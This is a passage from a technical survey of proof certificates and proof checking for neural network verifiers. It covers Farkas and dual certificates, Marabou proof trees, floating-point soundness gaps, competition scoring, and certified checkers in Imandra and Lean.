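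*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) gives the general form. The facts are Av ≤ b, where v lists all the variables, and the claim is g·v ≤ β. A dual certificate is a nonnegative vector λ for which λA = g and λ·b ≤ β. Multiplying Av ≤ b by λ then gives g·v ≤ λ·b ≤ β. By linear programming duality, such a λ exists whenever the claim follows from the facts and the facts don't contradict one another.

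In a deep network, back-substitution produces the multipliers. If the verifier stores the slope it used at each unstable neuron, a checker can repeat the substitution. For the seven-layer network above, doing this for both ends of every hidden neuron's range takes about 620 million multiplications, almost 800 times as many as with boxes. Checking still takes less work than the original verification if the slopes came from α-CROWN, which repeats the back-substitution at every step of its search.

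The multipliers don't have to be perfect. If the third one were 0.49 instead of 1/2, the sum would leave small amounts of z1, z2 and x1:

a1 + a2 ≤ 3 + 0.01·z1 + 0.01·z2 − 0.02·x1.

Substituting the ranges of these variables gives y ≤ 3.06. A checker that handles leftover terms this way can accept multipliers that the verifier computed with rounding errors, because inaccurate multipliers only loosen the bound. The checker's own arithmetic still has to be reliable.

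### Farkas certificates and proof trees

The same method can show that a violation is impossible. Suppose some input gave y ≥ 3.5. Adding −a1 − a2 ≤ −3.5 to the four facts cancels everything on the left and leaves 0 ≤ −0.5, a contradiction. The multipliers used to derive such a contradiction form a Farkas certificate. By the Farkas lemma, every system of linear inequalities without a solution has one.

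A verifier that splits the problem into cases needs one certificate per case. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced proofs of this kind for the verifier Marabou. A proof is a tree that records the splits, with a vector of multipliers at each leaf. The multipliers apply only to the equations. The checker uses them to combine the equations, inserts the ranges of the variables and tests whether the largest possible value of the combination is negative.

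In this format, ruling out y ≥ 2.5 for the example network requires a tree with three leaves. The differences d1 = a1 − z1 and d2 = a2 − z2 are never negative, and each is 0 when its neuron is on.

| Leaf | Combined equation | Largest value of the left side |
|---|---|---|
| first neuron off | a1 + a2 − y = 0 | 0 + 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| first on, second off | a1 + a2 − y = 0 | 2 + 0 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| both on | 2·x1 + d1 + d2 − y = 0 | 2 + 0 + 0 − 2.5 = −0.5 |

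In each leaf, the left side would have to equal 0 but can't exceed −0.5. The checker also confirms that the leaves cover all cases.

Marabou tightens ranges during its search, sometimes with rules that multipliers alone can't justify. For example, if a = ReLU(z) and a ≤ 5, then z ≤ 5. Each such step becomes a lemma with its own proof, and the lemmas can make the whole proof extremely large. The best algorithm in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* removes unneeded lemmas, which reduced average proof size by 37 to 82 per cent, depending on the benchmark, and checking time by 30 to 88 per cent. It added 7 to 20 per cent to the verifier's running time.

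### Where errors enter

A false proof can have several causes.

- **The rule is wrong.** If a transformer allowed a lower line of slope 1.2 at an unstable ReLU, the line would rise above the graph for positive z.
- **The code is wrong.** A programmer may, for instance, use the upper line for a term with a negative coefficient when computing an upper bound.
- **The verifier rounds in the wrong direction.** Computers usually store numbers to limited precision, so a computed upper bound can end up slightly below the true maximum.
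- **The verifier analysed something else.** George and colleagues warn that converting a network from one file format to another can change its meaning. A proof that uses the wrong convention for padding the edges of an image is a valid proof about a different network.

The usual defence against rounding error is to round outwards, with every lower bound rounded down and every upper bound rounded up. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) rechecked most of its interval certificates this way. It also tested bounds from auto_LiRPA, the library α,β-CROWN is built on. When the perturbation shrinks to zero, a valid lower bound on the margin can't exceed the margin the network computes for the unperturbed input. In one of the library's modes, 23 bounds exceeded it. The library's bounds had passed a separate check against sampled inputs.

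### How tests find false proofs

At VNN-COMP 2026, a tool lost 150 points for a wrong answer and earned 10 for a correct one. But the organisers generally don't know the right answer. When tools disagree, a claimed proof counts as wrong only if another tool submits a valid counterexample.

The tool SobolBox shows how much this test can miss. It samples a network's outputs, searches near the extremes and reports a property as proved if the resulting range contains no violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. Ladner and colleagues nevertheless list 204 properties as proved by SobolBox and only two errors of any kind.

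The error list also has 94 entries for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. The list combines incorrect answers with missing counterexamples, so it doesn't show how many false proofs there were.

Rounding makes even counterexamples hard to judge. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the input or output conditions by no more than a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another submitted an accepted counterexample to it. Since 2026, a counterexample must meet the input conditions exactly. If its output meets the conditions for a violation only within a tolerance of 10^−4, the tool still gets full points, but the counterexample can't be used against another tool's proof.

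*SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses the problem of unknown answers by training networks to have known counterexamples that a standard attack fails to find. A verifier that reports a property as proved despite such a counterexample must be wrong. The benchmark revealed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. VNN-COMP 2026 included 60 instances from it in the main track.

Developers can also test a verifier against ordinary runs of the network. The tool ACT checks whether sampled neuron values lie inside the computed bounds. A value outside the bounds proves there is an error, but finding no such value doesn't prove the bounds are correct.

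### The network that actually runs

Even a flawless verifier normally proves a statement about a network that computes with real numbers. The deployed network uses floating-point numbers, for which the order of addition matters. In 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives a slightly different result from 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). The order can change with the processor, the software library and the number of images processed at once.

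Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that this difference can hide deliberate misbehaviour. They added small components to a digit classifier that react to the precision or order of the arithmetic and cause wrong classifications. The network classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly in one kind of environment and 0.11 per cent in another.

They then ran eight verifiers in ten set-ups on the first 100 test images. All ten missed both the component that reacts to precision and the hardest of the three that react to order. All ten detected the easiest of those three, and four detected the intermediate one. No environment in the experiment triggered the hardest one, though some possible orders of addition would.

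These networks were designed to mislead verifiers, so the results don't show how often ordinary networks have the problem. They do show that exact arithmetic in the verifier doesn't solve it, because it makes the proof more reliable only for the real-number network. In general, outward rounding also protects only that network, but it covers the deployed one too if the verifier uses the same precision and the same fixed order of operations. Szász and colleagues expect practical solutions to need strong assumptions about the deployment environment. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error is easier to bound.

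Another approach is to verify the program that runs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) ran general software verifiers on 912 verification problems about neural network code, with 15 minutes for each. Most verdicts were inconclusive, and 3 per cent were wrong. CBMC, which gave the most conclusive verdicts, correctly found 66 programs safe and 305 unsafe, and its 121 wrong verdicts were all false alarms. Two of the other tools, 2LS and CPAChecker, correctly found only 12 and 18 programs safe, although about half of the programs are safe. Verifying the code directly narrows the gap between what is verified and what is deployed, but these tools often can't finish the proof.

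### Proving the transformers sound once

A wrong transformer can produce false proofs for any network, so it makes sense to prove each transformer sound before using it. Researchers usually do this by hand, but Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025) automate it in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*. Developers describe their transformers in a small language called ConstraintFlow, in which DeepPoly takes 20 lines. A tool called ProveSound then translates the soundness condition into queries for an automatic logic solver.

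For DeepPoly's upper line, the solver looks for numbers l < 0 < u and z between l and u such that

ReLU(z) > u(z − l)/(u − l).

There are none. If z is negative, the left side is 0 and the right side is at least 0. Otherwise the left side is z, and multiplying out gives z > u, which the range excludes.

Back-substitution is harder because the number of steps depends on the network. The description therefore includes a condition that must hold at every step. For a lower bound, the condition is that the current expression never exceeds the neuron it bounds. The tool proves that each replacement preserves this condition. To cover networks of any layout, it uses a symbolic network that represents any part of a network to which the transformer could apply.

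A soundness proof for an abstract transformer holds for networks with any number of layers, and nobody has to repeat it for each query. But the proof covers only the transformer's mathematical description, so users still have to trust the running code and its rounding. Singh and colleagues deliberately separate the description from the code because existing libraries are too large and complex for this kind of proof.

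*Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) uses ProveSound to test automatically generated transformers. When a transformer fails, the solver's counterexamples help measure how far it is from being sound.

*Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) comes closer to verifying the code that runs. It proves the correctness of the partitioning component of the verifier VERAPAK, which divides the input region into pieces. It also uses generated test cases to compare the Python program with the formal model. Users still have to trust the external verifiers that VERAPAK runs on the pieces.

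### A small checker with its own proof

Users of a proof-producing verifier need to trust its proof checker, but not its search. If Marabou makes a mistake, the proof should fail the check, and the user receives a warning. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's original checker is a C++ program that itself uses floating-point arithmetic.

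In 2025, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues presented a replacement in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*. Imandra is both a programming language and a theorem prover, so they could write the checker, run it and prove it correct in the same system. The checker computes with exact numbers. The correctness proof shows that a valid certificate at a leaf rules out every solution there, and that each split covers all solutions of the case above it. It then extends the result to the whole tree by induction. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, calls the checker the first certified one for neural network verification.

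The experiments used a network that predicts vehicle collisions and another that steers a robot. Both checkers accepted every proof. The times are averages per query.

| | Collision prediction | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU neurons | 137 | 32 |
| Proofs checked | 276 | 180 |
| Marabou's search | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| Original checker | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Checker in Imandra | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

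The original checker takes far less time than the search. The verified checker takes more than four times as long as the search, and hundreds or thousands of times as long as the original checker. Desmartin and colleagues attribute this partly to exact arithmetic and partly to data structures that make proofs easier but slow the program down. They expect better data structures to speed it up significantly.

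The tests also left out 50 proofs of 5 megabytes or more, and Marabou ran without the lemmas about ReLUs described above. Users still have to trust Imandra, the program that reads the proof, and the translation of the network and the property into Marabou's equations.

### Shorter proofs through a simpler network

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes splitting a proof into two parts, one proving the property for a simplified network and the other proving that the simplified network's outputs include every output of the original.

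To simplify a network, they remove neurons with similar ranges and add the combined effect of these ranges to the next layer as an interval. In the example network, removing a2, which lies in [0, 2], leaves

y = a1 + [0, 2].

For every input, the true y lies in this interval, so a proof about the simplified network also holds for the original. Here the interval gives y ≤ 4, which proves y ≤ 4.5 but not y ≤ 3.5. If the simplified network is too coarse, the method restores some detail and tries again.

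Both parts need a checker, but the proof about the smaller network should be shorter. Elboher and colleagues describe the method as work in progress and leave its evaluation for future work, so nobody has yet shown how much shorter the proofs become.

In Gokavarapu's proposal, a checker avoids rounding by confirming the dual and Farkas conditions with exact rational numbers, which are fractions of whole numbers. It can accept lemmas and conflicts from even an unreliable solver, as long as they come with valid multipliers. A conflict such as "both neurons off" would have its own Farkas certificate. The proposal includes soundness proofs and a plan for experiments. Users would still need to trust the checker's code and the translation of the network into inequalities.

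### Bound propagation in Lean

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant whose small core program, the kernel, checks every proof. George and colleagues defined neural networks, box analysis and CROWN-style bounds in Lean, so a bound and the network it describes refer to the same definition. An outside verifier can supply ranges, linear bounds and slopes, and a Lean program recomputes them before accepting the result.

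The experiment covered 30 properties of fully connected digit classifiers. In Lean, box analysis proved none of them, and CROWN-style bounds proved six, with or without optimised slopes. An outside α-CROWN program proved 13, but these results count as checked only after the Lean program has replayed them. The slower of the two CROWN-style runs in Lean took 22.6 seconds for the whole set, compared with about eight seconds for the outside program.

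These Lean runs used ordinary floating-point numbers, whose operations the kernel can't check. Users therefore have to trust that arithmetic, along with the Python program that converts the network files. George and colleagues also wrote an exact model of 32-bit arithmetic in Lean, but it is very slow. One step in the design of a safe controller took 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds with the exact model.

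Other proof assistants already have some of the necessary tools and proofs. George and colleagues mention tools in Isabelle for importing networks and proving properties about them. Desmartin and colleagues mention proofs of the Farkas lemma in Rocq's Mathematical Components library.

### Proofs in the verification competition

VNN-COMP has standard formats for networks, properties and counterexamples, but none for proofs. In 2026, a tool had to submit a counterexample to show that a property was false, but it could claim that a property was true without submitting a proof. Ladner and colleagues list mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal.

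A common format would have to cover several kinds of evidence. Marabou's trees contain Farkas multipliers, while the leading tools combine optimised slopes, splits, cutting planes and sometimes an exact solver. With such a format, it would matter less who wrote a verifier. Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, was created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. The competition recorded no errors for it, but the test used for every tool catches a false proof only if someone finds a counterexample.
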